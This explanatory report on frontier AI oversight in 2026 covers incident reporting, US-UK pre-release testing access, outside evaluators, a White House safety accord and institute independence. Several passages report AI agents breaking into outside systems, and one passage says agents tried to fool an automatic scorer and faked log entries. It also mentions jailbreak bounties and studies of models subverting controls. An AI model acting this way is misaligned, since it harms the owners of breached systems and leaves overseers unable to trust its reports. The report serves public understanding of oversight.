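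But a lower threshold need not be that low. If developers had to report whenever a model got into an outsider's system without permission, the rule would cover the Medicare, Hugging Face and Claude break-ins but not ordinary cheating. OpenAI's 19 published cases span about nine months, and some would not meet even this test. An agency could read that many reports in a week. In *Trust but Verify*, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) expect such incidents to become more frequent, so the number of reports will probably grow, but more frequent incidents also make it more important for officials to hear about them.

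Arnold and Llerena suggest ways to reduce the work of reporting. A company could send a brief notice first and a full account once it has dealt with the problem. It could report less urgent incidents in regular batches. Reports could also be anonymous, so a company that searches its records carefully doesn't look worse than one that never checks. But anonymity would be a mistake in a case like the Medicare breach, because officials would need to know whom to call.

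OpenAI had opposed SB 53, but in August it asked California to strengthen the law, according to Constantin's *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (2026). The legislature would probably have to make the change. The state's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the definitions of a frontier model and a frontier developer, but it isn't required to review the definition of an incident. New York's regulator, by contrast, has broad rulemaking authority, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). It could explain, for example, when faked logs count as deception, but it could not remove the requirement for actual harm from the other categories.

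## How do governments share access with one another?

American companies build most of the leading closed models, but attackers could use them against hospitals and banks all over the world. State reporting laws do not require a developer to warn a foreign victim's government, and other governments can usually test such a model before its release only if the developer agrees and the U.S. government does not object.

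### Joint work between Britain and the United States

US and British ministers signed a memorandum on AI testing on 1 April 2024, five months after the Bletchley summit. Their institutes were to develop common methods, run at least one joint exercise on a publicly available model and look into exchanging staff. The memorandum did not require companies to supply models, so the institutes depended on their own arrangements with developers. By the end of 2024, the institutes had tested two unreleased models together, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1.

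The partnership survived changes of government in both countries. In September 2025 the two governments signed a technology deal promising further cooperation between the institutes, but American officials suspended it three months later in a trade dispute. The testing seems to have continued, since UK AISI and the US government both helped Anthropic test Fable 5 before its launch in June 2026.

### The international network

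The International Network of AI Safety Institutes launched in San Francisco in November 2024 with ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. In December 2025 the members renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The United Kingdom took over as coordinator.

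The network's main technical work has been a series of joint exercises. In the first, American, British and Singaporean testers ran the same tests on Llama 3.1 405B, a Meta model with published weights, and found that small differences in method could change the results. For instance, two teams may get different scores because one words its questions slightly differently, so a government cannot safely rely on another's score unless they use common methods.

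In the second exercise, members tested two open models in ten languages, including Japanese, Swahili and Telugu, to see whether safeguards that work in English also work in other languages. They found that the safeguards' effectiveness can vary by language. If developers have neglected a country's language, that country has good reason to run such tests itself. The third exercise covered agents, with one part on fraud and leaks of sensitive information and another on hacking. The testers focused on how to measure an agent's behaviour and did not try to rank the models.

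This work helps smaller institutes learn from larger ones, but each member of the network has to make its own arrangements with developers for access to unreleased models. Britain's access to a new Claude model, for example, does not extend to Kenya.

### How Britain lost access

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 at the start of September 2026, and UK AISI had not seen them by then. Kelly (2026) reported in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* that this was the first time Anthropic had left the institute out of its pre-release tests.

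At first nobody explained why Anthropic had withheld Mythos 5.1 from UK AISI. Weeks earlier, the institute had reported that Mythos 5 attacked a real software project, so some people might have suspected that Anthropic was punishing it. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Withholds Mythos 5.1 From UK Agency* (2026) noted that the company had not linked its decision to those findings. According to Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026), people in Britain feared that only the US government would review frontier models in future.

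On 22 September Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Two days later Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies not to share new models with UK AISI until the US government had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026). A senior administration official told Politico that the White House wanted to make sure American systems were secure before companies shared them with partners. The official justified the request by saying "they're American companies" and called it standing policy for every new frontier model.

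A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day. Anthropic and OpenAI declined to comment. Anthropic had already announced that only a set of American organisations had access to Mythos 5.1 and that it was working with the US government to add domestic and international partners "as quickly as possible". Stan reports that UK AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged that the institute did not have access to the model.

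The official's explanation is plausible for Mythos 5.1 but leaves some questions open. UK AISI tested GPT-6 Astra before its public release on 3 September, at about the time Anthropic was withholding Mythos 5.1. American officials may have finished testing Astra sooner. If so, US-first testing doesn't have to exclude Britain, as long as the American review ends well before the launch.

The request also did not keep the underlying model from foreign users, because Fable 5.1, which went on general sale, is the same model as Mythos 5.1 with different safeguards. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), even Fable 5.1 lets users look for vulnerabilities in source code. A customer could therefore use Fable 5.1 to search for flaws while British government scientists could not test Mythos 5.1, the version with fewer safeguards.

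The timing was also bad because, in the same document, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from "very low" to "low". Recent incidents in hacking tests had made the company less certain, and UK AISI had investigated one of the most serious of them. METR tested the new model, but mainly for its ability to speed up AI research, so its work could not replace UK AISI's.

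### The reversal

On 11 October the *Telegraph* reported that the Trump administration had changed its mind and that American developers could again give UK AISI early access without getting into trouble for it, according to *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), a Reuters story carried by The Straits Times. The White House, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately comment.

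In *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*, Butcher (2026) attributes the change to private lobbying by Kanishka Narayan, the British AI minister. Butcher also lists Google DeepMind among the companies whose models UK AISI could see again, although Politico had named only OpenAI and Anthropic. If Google DeepMind, a London company, had also withheld its models, it did so nine months after promising the British government "priority technical access".

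The 17-day gap that Cavanaugh and Camilleri describe matches the time between the two newspaper reports. But Britain's wait for Mythos 5.1 began at the start of September and lasted about 40 days. Earlier access would have been of limited use for part of that time, because UK AISI resumed most of its work after its July incident only around 1 October, with help from the National Cyber Security Centre. It could still have tested the model's safeguards or run sealed simulations like those it used for GPT-6 Astra.

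Access has since resumed at least in part. UK AISI's study of the July incident, published on 23 October, covered Mythos 5.1 as well as older models. UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, gave results for OpenAI models with their hacking safeguards switched off. The institute wrote that it expected to test other companies' models. Neither publication establishes when developers now hand over their models.

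The two governments have published no terms for the restored access. Developers may share models with Britain again but are not required to, and the White House could repeat its request before the next launch. Britain has meanwhile been preparing to rely less on voluntary cooperation. Butcher reports that Narayan planned to require operators of critical infrastructure to report AI-related security breaches, while Prime Minister Andy Burnham has promised to pursue common international standards when Britain chairs the G20 in 2027.

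### What other allies get

The June export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 made no exception for allies. When Lutnick first relaxed them, American organisations regained access to Mythos 5, but foreign ones generally had to wait until he lifted the remaining controls. Even after that, the administration was choosing which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI, according to *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (Constantin, 2026). A German power company that wanted early access might therefore need approval from both Washington and the developer.

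European politicians had been complaining about an American "kill switch" since 2025, when the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court lost his Microsoft email account after Trump imposed sanctions on him. Microsoft denied cutting off the court's services. The June order was a stronger example because thousands of customers who had not been accused of any wrongdoing lost access to two models within hours. But Americans lost access too, so the order did not single out Europe.

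European companies can protect themselves by keeping a copy of an open model, which nobody can switch off remotely. However, open models are still some months behind closed ones in hacking. This gap matters most to defenders when criminals can already use the better closed models.

Unlike other foreign bodies, the EU AI Office can demand access by law. But Anthropic could argue that Mythos 5.1, which it offered only to American organisations, was never on the European market and so was outside the AI Act. The Office could answer that Fable 5.1 is the same model and is on general sale. If the Office won that argument while the White House was asking Anthropic to share nothing, the company would have to choose between a European fine and a dispute with the US government. No such case is publicly known, and the Office's preference for informal talks makes one less likely.

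Japan has taken a voluntary approach. Its AI Safety Institute signed a memorandum of cooperation with Anthropic in October 2025, mainly to work together on evaluation. UK AISI regularly tests unreleased American models, but neither Japan's institute nor Australia's newer one is publicly known to do so.

Companies have also widened access for defenders since the autumn. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) invites organisations that work on cybersecurity or biomedical research to apply for Mythos through the company's verification programmes. OpenAI takes applications for a specialised hacking model, described in *GPT‑6 Cyber*. A foreign hospital that is given access can look for flaws in its own systems, but this does not show its government how dangerous the model would be without safeguards.

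### The Paris Call and contact with China

On 9 November 2026, six countries, including France and Canada, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security with ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. According to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026), the signatories promised to alert one another to serious incidents and to allow outside testing "where appropriate". They set no deadlines and did not agree on how much risk is acceptable.

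The promised alerts could tell governments about flaws sooner. With a working alert system, Australia might have heard about the flaw in its Medicare website in August instead of September. But the promise sets no deadline, so OpenAI could have waited just as long without breaking it. The phrase "where appropriate" also lets a company decide that testing by a particular government is not appropriate.

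The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. The US absence matters most for testing, because the White House showed in September that it could interrupt an ally's access with a request. A promise by OpenAI or Anthropic to work with foreign testers is less reliable if the US government has not made the same promise.

Contact with China has been much more limited. China signed the Bletchley declaration in 2023, and American and Chinese officials held talks on AI risks in Geneva in May 2024. That November, President Biden and President Xi Jinping agreed that humans, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. China did not help found the international network, and there is no publicly known arrangement for Chinese and American officials to test each other's unreleased models.

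The United States and China are unlikely to give each other access to their models for hacking tests, because the tests would show each side what the other can do. Alerting each other to incidents would be easier. If an American agent broke into a Chinese hospital by accident, Beijing might take it for a deliberate attack. A quick message that named the affected system and explained how to stop the agent could prevent that misunderstanding without revealing how the model works.

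### Should the United States test first?

The best argument for US-first testing is that one government has to go first. If ten governments each wanted a month to test every new model before release, developers would delay their launches for most of a year or stop cooperating. With one government in charge, a company knows whom to contact, and officials can stop a dangerous model from spreading while they work out what it can do. American officials also answer to American voters, who expect them to protect American hospitals before foreign ones.

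Secrecy is a weaker argument against giving Britain access. Every extra tester could leak something, and the July incident showed that UK AISI's tests could go badly wrong. But the institute generally uses models through a private connection, so it doesn't need a copy of the weights. The danger is probably greater at the companies themselves. Butcher reports that Geoffrey Irving, UK AISI's former chief scientist, told the *Guardian* that their security would not stop "an adversarial country from stealing the models".

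American officials may also worry, less publicly, that a model that finds unknown flaws could be as useful to British spies as to American ones. UK AISI works closely with the National Cyber Security Centre, which is part of GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency. There is no evidence that this worry motivated the request, but it would explain why officials wanted their own systems patched before even a close ally saw the model.

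How much the other government loses depends on how long it has to wait. In the earlier example of Heron, the American review ends on 14 April and the public launch is on 26 May. If UK AISI starts when the Americans finish, it has six weeks, unless the developer cuts the partner stage to three days. If both governments start on 15 March, UK AISI gets at least a month without delaying the launch.

Some duplication is useful because teams that look for jailbreaks in different ways will find more of them, although running the same standard test twice wastes some effort. The United States would lose most from doing without Britain's testers, because UK AISI has far more money than CAISI and has published much of the best evidence on how frontier models behave. If British testers report a flaw after a model's launch, the developer can still fix it, but criminals may have found it by then.

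Delay also leaves allies exposed to flaws in software they use in common with the United States. If American officials find a flaw in a widely used program and fix only their own systems, British hospitals remain vulnerable. The two countries handled the cryptography findings better, because the NSA shared them early enough for British officials to reassure the public within a day of the American warning.

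That precedent favours parallel testing with Britain, which already has the staff, secure systems and long experience of keeping American secrets, but it doesn't justify the same access for every member of the international network. Most members lack the staff to test a model, so prompt warnings and a summary of the test results would be more useful to them than a month of access.

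## What can outside evaluators, auditors and staff do?

While UK AISI was waiting for Claude Mythos 5.1 in September 2026, METR had already tested the same underlying model. METR is an American non-profit that measures what AI agents can do on their own, and Anthropic chose to give it access. Evaluators like METR don't answer to the White House or to British ministers, but they too can usually test a model only if its developer lets them.

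### What each kind of outsider can see

Private evaluators generally get the most access. Developers let METR and Apollo Research test unreleased models and sometimes read their raw chain of thought. Apollo studies whether models secretly work against the people who train them. An external auditor needs other kinds of access, such as to a company's internal rules and records, and to its staff for interviews.

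Academic researchers mostly test products that anyone can buy, or models with published weights. They can publish without a company's approval, but they take some legal risk. A researcher who jailbreaks a chatbot often breaks its terms of use, and the company can close the account. In 2024 hundreds of researchers signed an open letter asking AI companies for a safe harbour, a promise not to ban or sue people who test models in good faith. Since 2022 the US Justice Department has told prosecutors not to charge good-faith security researchers under the main federal hacking law. But that policy may not cover jailbreaks that have nothing to do with hacking, and it doesn't stop a company from suing.

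In a bug bounty, a company invites people to attack its system and pays those who succeed. In February 2025, Anthropic challenged the public to get past classifiers meant to stop its model from answering eight questions about chemical weapons. By its count, 339 people spent about 3,700 hours trying. Four succeeded on all eight questions, one of them with a universal jailbreak, and Anthropic paid out $55,000. An earlier contest with 183 invited people had produced no universal jailbreak. Having more attackers probably helped, though Anthropic had also changed the classifiers between the two contests.

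People who enter bounty programs may have to keep their findings secret. When OpenAI offered $25,000 in 2025 for a universal jailbreak of ChatGPT Agent's biological safeguards, entrants had to sign a confidentiality agreement that covered their prompts and findings.

Campaign groups see only what is public or what they can get through the courts, which is why Protect Democracy sued to obtain the US review framework. Employees see far more than any of these outsiders, but they sign confidentiality agreements when they join.

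### How a contract shapes the findings

METR takes no payment for its risk assessments but accepts access to the models and free use of them, according to its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*. An evaluator that depends on a developer's fees has a reason to soften any report that might lose it the next contract. Free use of the models is less of a temptation because METR can put it only toward research, though it was still worth about $400,000 in one recent investigation.

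Access and control over the text varied a good deal across three assessments: an August 2025 study of OpenAI's GPT-5; METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), on agents that AI companies use internally; and METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), on the Hugging Face attack.

| | GPT-5 | Frontier Risk Report | Hugging Face investigation |
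|---|---|---|---|
| Companies | OpenAI | Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI | OpenAI |
| What METR saw | The unreleased model, its reasoning, and answers to questions about its training | Each company's best internal models, raw chain of thought, and private information on how it used and monitored AI | About 1,300 transcripts with raw reasoning, and over 70,000 messages and files |
| Company's control over the text | Had to approve it | Approved which private evidence METR could publish; no editorial control | Could remove any non-public information except the scope and terms |

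METR judged GPT-5 unlikely to cause a catastrophe by speeding up AI research, copying itself or sabotaging its developer. OpenAI had given METR information about the model's training that companies rarely share, and in return OpenAI's lawyers and communications staff had to approve METR's report. METR disclosed this condition and noted that none of its other published reports had it. Readers could therefore allow for OpenAI's influence, but they couldn't see how it had affected the report.

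METR got better terms for the Frontier Risk Report, with the law firm Neal & Leroy (2026) advising on the negotiations. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) explains that wider access let METR estimate an upper limit on the risk without the caveats its earlier studies had needed. METR also found regular checks of a whole company more promising than a check of one model at its launch. Most of the agents that broke into other people's systems that summer were running in internal tests, which supports this view.

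The Hugging Face investigation was much more hurried. Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another non-profit, spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. OpenAI had planned for two days. In private drafts, the visitors raised questions and pointed out gaps in the data, and OpenAI then invited them back.

According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*, OpenAI had reported that the agents broke in to steal the solutions to a hacking test. METR's investigators concluded instead that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the automatic scoring worked. Many had been given tasks that were accidentally impossible, so they were looking for a way to fool the scorer. If METR is right, securing the answers better would not have removed the agents' reason to break in. The agents had also faked entries in about 7 percent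 of the transcripts METR evaluated, always on a small scale.

OpenAI decided which dates METR could investigate. The agreed scope excluded a later break-in to OpenAI's own systems, as well as the company's investigation and planned repairs. METR could therefore describe what the agents did but not judge how well OpenAI responded. METR's private report quoted more than a hundred passages of the agents' reasoning, and OpenAI allowed thirty in the public report. The transcripts were so long that METR had to have AI agents do much of the reading, though it said these agents were often unreliable.

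The report appeared on the forum LessWrong as *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior reasoning*. A commenter there blamed OpenAI for these terms and asked for access like that of the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American plane crashes. The board can demand evidence by law, and airlines do not choose which part of a flight it examines.

### Assessors inside OpenAI

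Anthropic pledged in 2026 to bring in independent evaluators with the same access as its employees, and on 12 September Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, announced pilots with the research organisations METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce.

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a four-month pilot in which six people from Apollo will work inside OpenAI and study whether models try to subvert controls during training, tests and internal use. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week visit to review how well OpenAI's own tests detect deception and manipulation.

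The evaluators will work under what Apollo calls "scoped rules of access". NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that many safety researchers think this falls far short of Altman's promise. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, agrees but is glad the pilots are happening, because the partners are credible and OpenAI invited them voluntarily.

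The researchers have a point, because an employee who notices something odd in another team's logs can follow it up, while an evaluator with a fixed scope has to ask before doing so. But Apollo secured the right to publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work, so if OpenAI refuses it something important, readers should at least find out.

OpenAI's rules for the pilots also cover conflicts of interest and "cool off" periods. These rules matter because people move between outside evaluators and AI developers. Mikita Balesni, for example, was a founding member of Apollo before he worked on OpenAI's alignment tests.

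### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 six executives signed a two-page accord with President Trump. They were Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia, Elon Musk for xAI (now part of his company SpaceX) and Greg Brockman, president of OpenAI. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign. Duball gives the accord another title, the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*.

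*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four commitments. Each company should have controls that monitor its models during training and use, including for hacking and for biological and chemical risks. An internal team should check that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems. An independent "external auditor or evaluator" should also assess the controls. An independent committee of the board should oversee all of this and receive everyone's reports.

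None of this is legally binding. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and praised the companies for "self-policing" (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). The accord says it may make sense to turn the steps into law "over time".

Five days after the signing, Trump named the leaders of a task force called the Super Intelligence Force (Ruberry, 2026, *Trump unveils AI task force*). Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it and helps run its working group on the accord. The task force adopted its charter on 15 October (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*) and then had 120 days, until 12 February 2027, to settle how the government should handle AI. Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, is to build a system through which companies warn the government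 early about breaches and jailbreaks. The leaders told companies that "delayed notification" would "not be tolerated", but they discussed no new rules at their first meeting, so it is unclear what they would do about a late report.

The accord had no dates until 3 December, when the task force met the six companies. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists what they agreed. By 31 December, each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a roadmap for its technical controls. By 31 January 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls. The board committees have a softer deadline, as each company "will aim to" have its committee meet by 31 January to review compliance, according to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

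The order of these steps is awkward because the auditors arrive a month before the standards they will audit against have to exist. If they help write the standards during that month, they will later be checking their own work. The board committees may also have to review compliance with standards that are only days old.

The published commitments leave out most of what an outsider would need to know to trust an audit. They set no qualifications for auditors and don't list the records an auditor may see. Stan points out that they also set no deadline for finishing an audit. The companies have not promised to publish the results either, so a damning report could go no further than the board.

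It isn't clear that the accord requires a company to hire what most people would call an auditor. According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI presents its embedded assessors as part of complying with the accord, and the accord's wording, "auditor or evaluator", probably allows this. But Apollo could do excellent work on whether models scheme without ever learning whether OpenAI's staff follow up on alerts from the company's own monitoring.

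### What makes a financial audit credible

Companies have paid outsiders to check their accounts for well over a century, and this has sometimes failed badly. In 2000 the energy company Enron paid the accounting firm Arthur Andersen about $25 million to audit it and another $27 million for other work. Enron collapsed the next year, after hiding huge debts. Congress responded in 2002 with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, the source of several conditions in this table.

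| | Audit of a company listed in the US | White House accord |
|---|---|---|
| Who may do it | Licensed accountants from a registered firm | Not stated |
| What they check against | Public accounting standards | The company's own internal standards |
| Who appoints them | A board committee of independent directors | The company; not stated whether the board or management |
| Conflicts of interest | Law bans most consulting for the same client | Must be "independent", with no definition |
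| When they finish | In time for the annual report | Not stated |
| Who sees the opinion | Everyone | The board committee |
| Who checks the auditors | A national oversight board | Nobody named |

The company being audited still pays the auditor. This suggests that payment need not compromise an AI audit if other rules deter the auditor from favoring its client. METR's refusal to accept fees is a sensible substitute until those rules exist.

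A listed company also can't easily go without an audit, because investors and stock exchanges insist on one. If an AI company dismissed its auditor in February 2027, it would break a promise to the president but would not break any law.

Even perfect rules would not yet let an AI auditor certify that a model is safe, because nobody has an agreed way to measure whether a model is aligned. Financial auditing doesn't have this problem, since accountants broadly agree on how to count cash. For now, an AI auditor can confirm that a company ran its monitoring and dealt with the alerts.

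### The dismissals at OpenAI

Outsiders depend heavily on the employees who guide them. On 1 October 2026 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had dismissed Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Balesni, all members of its safety staff. Korbak had been METR's technical contact for the Hugging Face investigation, and Balesni had also worked on it.

OpenAI accused the three researchers of a "breach of trust". *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026) reports that, according to the company, an investigation found they had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information, and the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". OpenAI told Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, that it had found a pattern of misconduct. It gave no specifics and did not link the dismissals to METR.

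Korbak, Wang and Balesni gave their side in a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, and in posts on social media. Korbak said that OpenAI told him verbally, not in writing, that the reason was how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he replied. According to the letter, OpenAI was writing its policies for the investigation as it went along, and he had tried to follow them as they stood.

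Wang's case concerned her access to an executive's email, which she had been given for recruiting. She later asked the IT department to remove the access, but it failed to do so. She then opened a sensitive message by accident and, by her account, reported it within minutes. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep models' reasoning readable to humans. He said he removed sensitive details from anything he shared and believed senior managers supported the work. He thinks OpenAI dismissed all three for putting safety ahead of the company's short-term interests. The three also deny leaking a story about OpenAI's Astra model to a news site.

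The public evidence doesn't show who is right. Employers often have legal reasons not to discuss former staff, and Wang confirms that she opened an email she wasn't meant to see. But the explanations the three describe have little in common, and OpenAI has not published the rules it says they broke. Without those rules, remaining employees can't tell how much they may say to an evaluator, even if every dismissal was justified. Korbak and colleagues asked OpenAI to state clearly how staff may work with outside groups.

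They also feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal to end its work with METR or give auditors much less access. OpenAI did not end its work with METR, which was one of the four groups it announced in November. The worry about access seems more justified, because the pilots fall far short of what Altman promised.

### What protects staff who speak up

American law would probably not protect an employee who told METR more than their employer allowed. California's SB 53, which has the most specific protection for AI staff, covers warnings to the state Attorney General, to federal authorities, and to managers or colleagues with the power to investigate the problem. It does not cover warnings to journalists, other AI companies or private evaluators such as METR.

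The law also protects only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. They must have reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger resulting from a catastrophic risk, or that it has broken SB 53. An engineer on a product team who finds the same problem has to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which mainly covers reports of illegal conduct. An employee who does qualify has fairly strong protection. If she shows that her warning contributed to her dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway.

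The largest developers must also offer an anonymous internal reporting channel and give anyone who uses it monthly updates. Current and former employees of AI companies asked for something similar in a 2024 open letter, reprinted in VentureBeat's *More OpenAI researchers slam company on safety*. They argued that ordinary whistleblower law focuses on illegal activity, while many of the risks that worried them were not yet regulated. They also wanted the freedom to go public if other channels failed, which SB 53 does not give them.

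The European Union's general whistleblower directive has covered breaches of the AI Act since 2 August 2026. It protects contractors as well as employees, but it protects people who go to the press only in limited cases, such as when the authorities have failed to act. In the United States, senators introduced an AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025, but it does not appear to have become law.

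### Independence without power

Some people hope that outsiders can provide the independence that governments lack. A private evaluator has no trade policy to defend or foreign rival to embarrass. When the White House asked companies to withhold new models from UK AISI, METR could still do its work. METR also publicly offered an explanation of the Hugging Face attack that differed from OpenAI's.

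But METR was unusually frank about the pressure it felt. It wrote that it depends on good relations with companies and knew its investigation might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in future. These worries affected its judgement calls on drafting, editing and redactions, though it stands by its conclusions. METR's need to be invited back can make a report gentler even if every sentence in it is accurate.

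Government testers feel some of the same pressure, but their governments have other ways to get cooperation. The EU can fine a company, and the Commerce Department showed in June that it could get a model taken offline. METR can only publish or stop working with a company, so private evaluators depend on developers' goodwill for access even more than governments do.

Public office doesn't guarantee access, though. In August Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, asked OpenAI for its logs of the summer's incidents. On 2 September, a week after METR had reported on more than a thousand transcripts, Casar (2026) complained that the company had not released the logs. Congress can compel a company to hand over documents, but an individual member can't do so by writing a letter.

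Outsiders who work without needing anyone's permission have the most freedom but the least information. METR was able to test two DeepSeek models in early 2025 without the developer's involvement because the weights were public. The researchers who revealed that OpenAI's agents had taken over a German wiki also had no agreement with the developer. They could count the agents' posts, but only OpenAI had the records that might explain why the agents wrote them.

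Discoveries like these can also create goodwill. METR's team first arrived at OpenAI on 29 July, 13 days after Hugging Face told the public about the attack. A company has much less to lose by inviting investigators after an attack is public.

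## Can a government tester stay independent?

CAISI and UK AISI depend on developers for access, much as METR does. They also work for governments that buy AI, use it for spying and want domestic companies to succeed. A tester in that position might go easy on a company its government favours, or be hard on one its government dislikes.

Outsiders can judge an institute's independence only indirectly, by checking who appoints and directs its staff, who funds it, who supplies its models, computing power and expertise, and who decides what it publishes.

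### Who appoints and directs the staff?

CAISI has struggled to keep a director. Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, took over in April 2026, and the White House removed him four days later. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that people attribute his removal partly to the administration's hostility to Anthropic. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned after a few months. Since then, the head of NIST has also been CAISI's acting director, according to ABC News.

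White House officials have also taken a larger part in running CAISI. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) cites a report by The Information that around April, Commerce Secretary Lutnick invited Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, to manage CAISI with him. By October the administration was planning to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross. A White House official said coordination problems with the Commerce Department had shown the need for the move.

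On 8 November the Associated Press, in a story carried by ABC News, reported that CAISI officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. It cited two former government officials, who stayed anonymous to protect current staff. Critics feared that CAISI might alter or tone down its findings to please the industry. The White House did not answer specific questions about CAISI, but sent a statement about Trump's Super Intelligence Force and a report on AI risks that he had commissioned from his science advisers.

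There is no public evidence that anyone at the White House has changed a test result. But an informal arrangement makes this hard to rule out, because an adviser can ask for a milder conclusion by phone and leave no record.

UK AISI is just as close to the centre of government. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, also advises the Prime Minister on AI. Transformer reports that a former chief AI officer of GCHQ became its interim director in September 2025. Henry de Zoete has since taken over. The main difference is that no British government is known to have dismissed one of its directors within days.

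### Who pays?

Both institutes are publicly funded, so neither has to please a paying client as a private auditor does. CAISI's funding is less secure. According to Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 Appropriations Tech Funding in Commerce Justice and Science Bill*, Congress set aside "no less than" $55 million for NIST's AI work in the 2026 financial year but only "up to" $10 million of it for CAISI, so officials could spend less on CAISI.

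Published figures for CAISI's budget differ because they cover different things. *NIST Budget Update*, a presentation by NIST officials Gates and Szakal (2026), gives the agency's own figures.

| Amount per year | What it is | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Up to $10 million | Congress's allocation for 2026 | Federal Budget IQ |
| $11 million | NIST's figure for CAISI before the increase it wants | Gates and Szakal |
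| About $15 million | The 2026 allocation plus half of a two-year, $10 million loan from a federal technology fund | Transformer |
| $20 million | Ceiling in a House bill | Transformer |
| $28 million | NIST's request for 2027 | Gates and Szakal |
| $100 million | Proposal in a draft House bill | Transformer |

UK AISI has almost six times CAISI's funding according to Transformer, which puts CAISI's at $15 million, and about eight times according to the Associated Press, which puts it at $10 million. Both comparisons imply that UK AISI receives roughly $80 million to $90 million a year.

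UK AISI also has more than three times as many staff. NIST's *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Submission* lists 93 positions for all of the agency's AI work, of which CAISI is only a part, and includes a request for 34 more.

NIST requested the money partly to speed up the global adoption of American AI and secure "marketplace dominance over foreign competitors". The money would also fund hacking and weapons tests. But a tester whose budget depends on helping American companies sell abroad has a reason to keep quiet about an American model's flaws.

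### Who supplies the models, computing power and people?

Developers supply the unreleased models, and an underfunded tester may rely on them for much else. METR once received free model use worth about $400,000 for a single investigation. At that price, CAISI's first 40 evaluations would have cost $16 million, more than its annual budget. Most tests probably cost far less, but the potential expense would make Anthropic's offer of staff and computing power for joint research tempting.

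Accepting such help isn't corrupt, but the company can withdraw it. Its engineers may also learn what the testers are looking for. If a test keeps crashing, for example, the quickest way to fix it may be to show the failing task to someone who works on the model.

The testers and the developers also hire from the same small group of people. Paul Christiano, CAISI's head of AI safety, used to lead work on alignment at OpenAI. Leung and Geoffrey Irving, UK AISI's former chief scientist, also worked at OpenAI. Staff can also leave government for companies that pay much more than a government can, so a scientist may be testing a model built by a future employer.

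A ban on hiring from AI companies would leave the institutes with few people who know how frontier models work. A more practical rule would keep recent employees of a company off tests of that company's models and make staff wait before joining a developer they have tested. The removal of Burns shows a different danger, that a government may judge officials' loyalty by where they used to work.

### Who decides what to publish?

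The Congressional Research Service notes that the original American testing agreements did not provide for public transparency. CAISI still published some of its work, including assessments of Chinese models in September 2025 and May 2026. In June 2026 the administration told it to stop publishing.

Members of Congress began asking in August about the lack of published research from CAISI. Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, objected in a letter to Cairncross and Kratsios. He noted that CAISI's reports had helped American businesses avoid unsafe Chinese models, and asked the two men to allow publication "to the extent possible" (Office of Senator Budd, 2026). According to the Associated Press, CAISI was still not publishing its research in November.

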